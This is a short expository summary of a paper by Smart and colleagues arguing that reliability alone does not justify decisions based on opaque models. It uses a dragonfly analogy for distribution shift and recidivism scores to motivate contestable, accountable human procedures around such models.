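*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who act on an opaque model's output are implicitly reliabilists, since the model's success rate is their only justification. The paper finds this acceptable for identifying birds. An expert birdwatcher can't fully explain how she recognises a species either, and a well-trained classifier may be more reliable than she is.

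Smart and colleagues warn that a reliable process can still go wrong in an unusual environment. Dragonflies find water by the way its surface polarises light, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they land in it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues therefore advise developers to check regularly whether a model still fits the population it serves.

Smart and colleagues argue that when a model affects people's lives, decisions based on it need moral justification as well as reliability. This requires that the person affected can contest the decision and that somebody is accountable for it. In many places, for example, judges consult scores that estimate how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again. A score may accurately describe a group of 10,000 prisoners without giving a reason to think that a particular prisoner will reoffend, and that prisoner can't argue with the model or tell it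 about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore propose a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model, through which people can challenge its outputs and hold its designers and users responsible.

Their argument would apply even to a very accurate model, but the right to contest a decision matters more when the environment may have misled the system. Each successful appeal identifies an error and can supply a label that does not come from the model. However, prisoners have reason to appeal only against scores that are too high, so appeals would seldom reveal scores that are too low.
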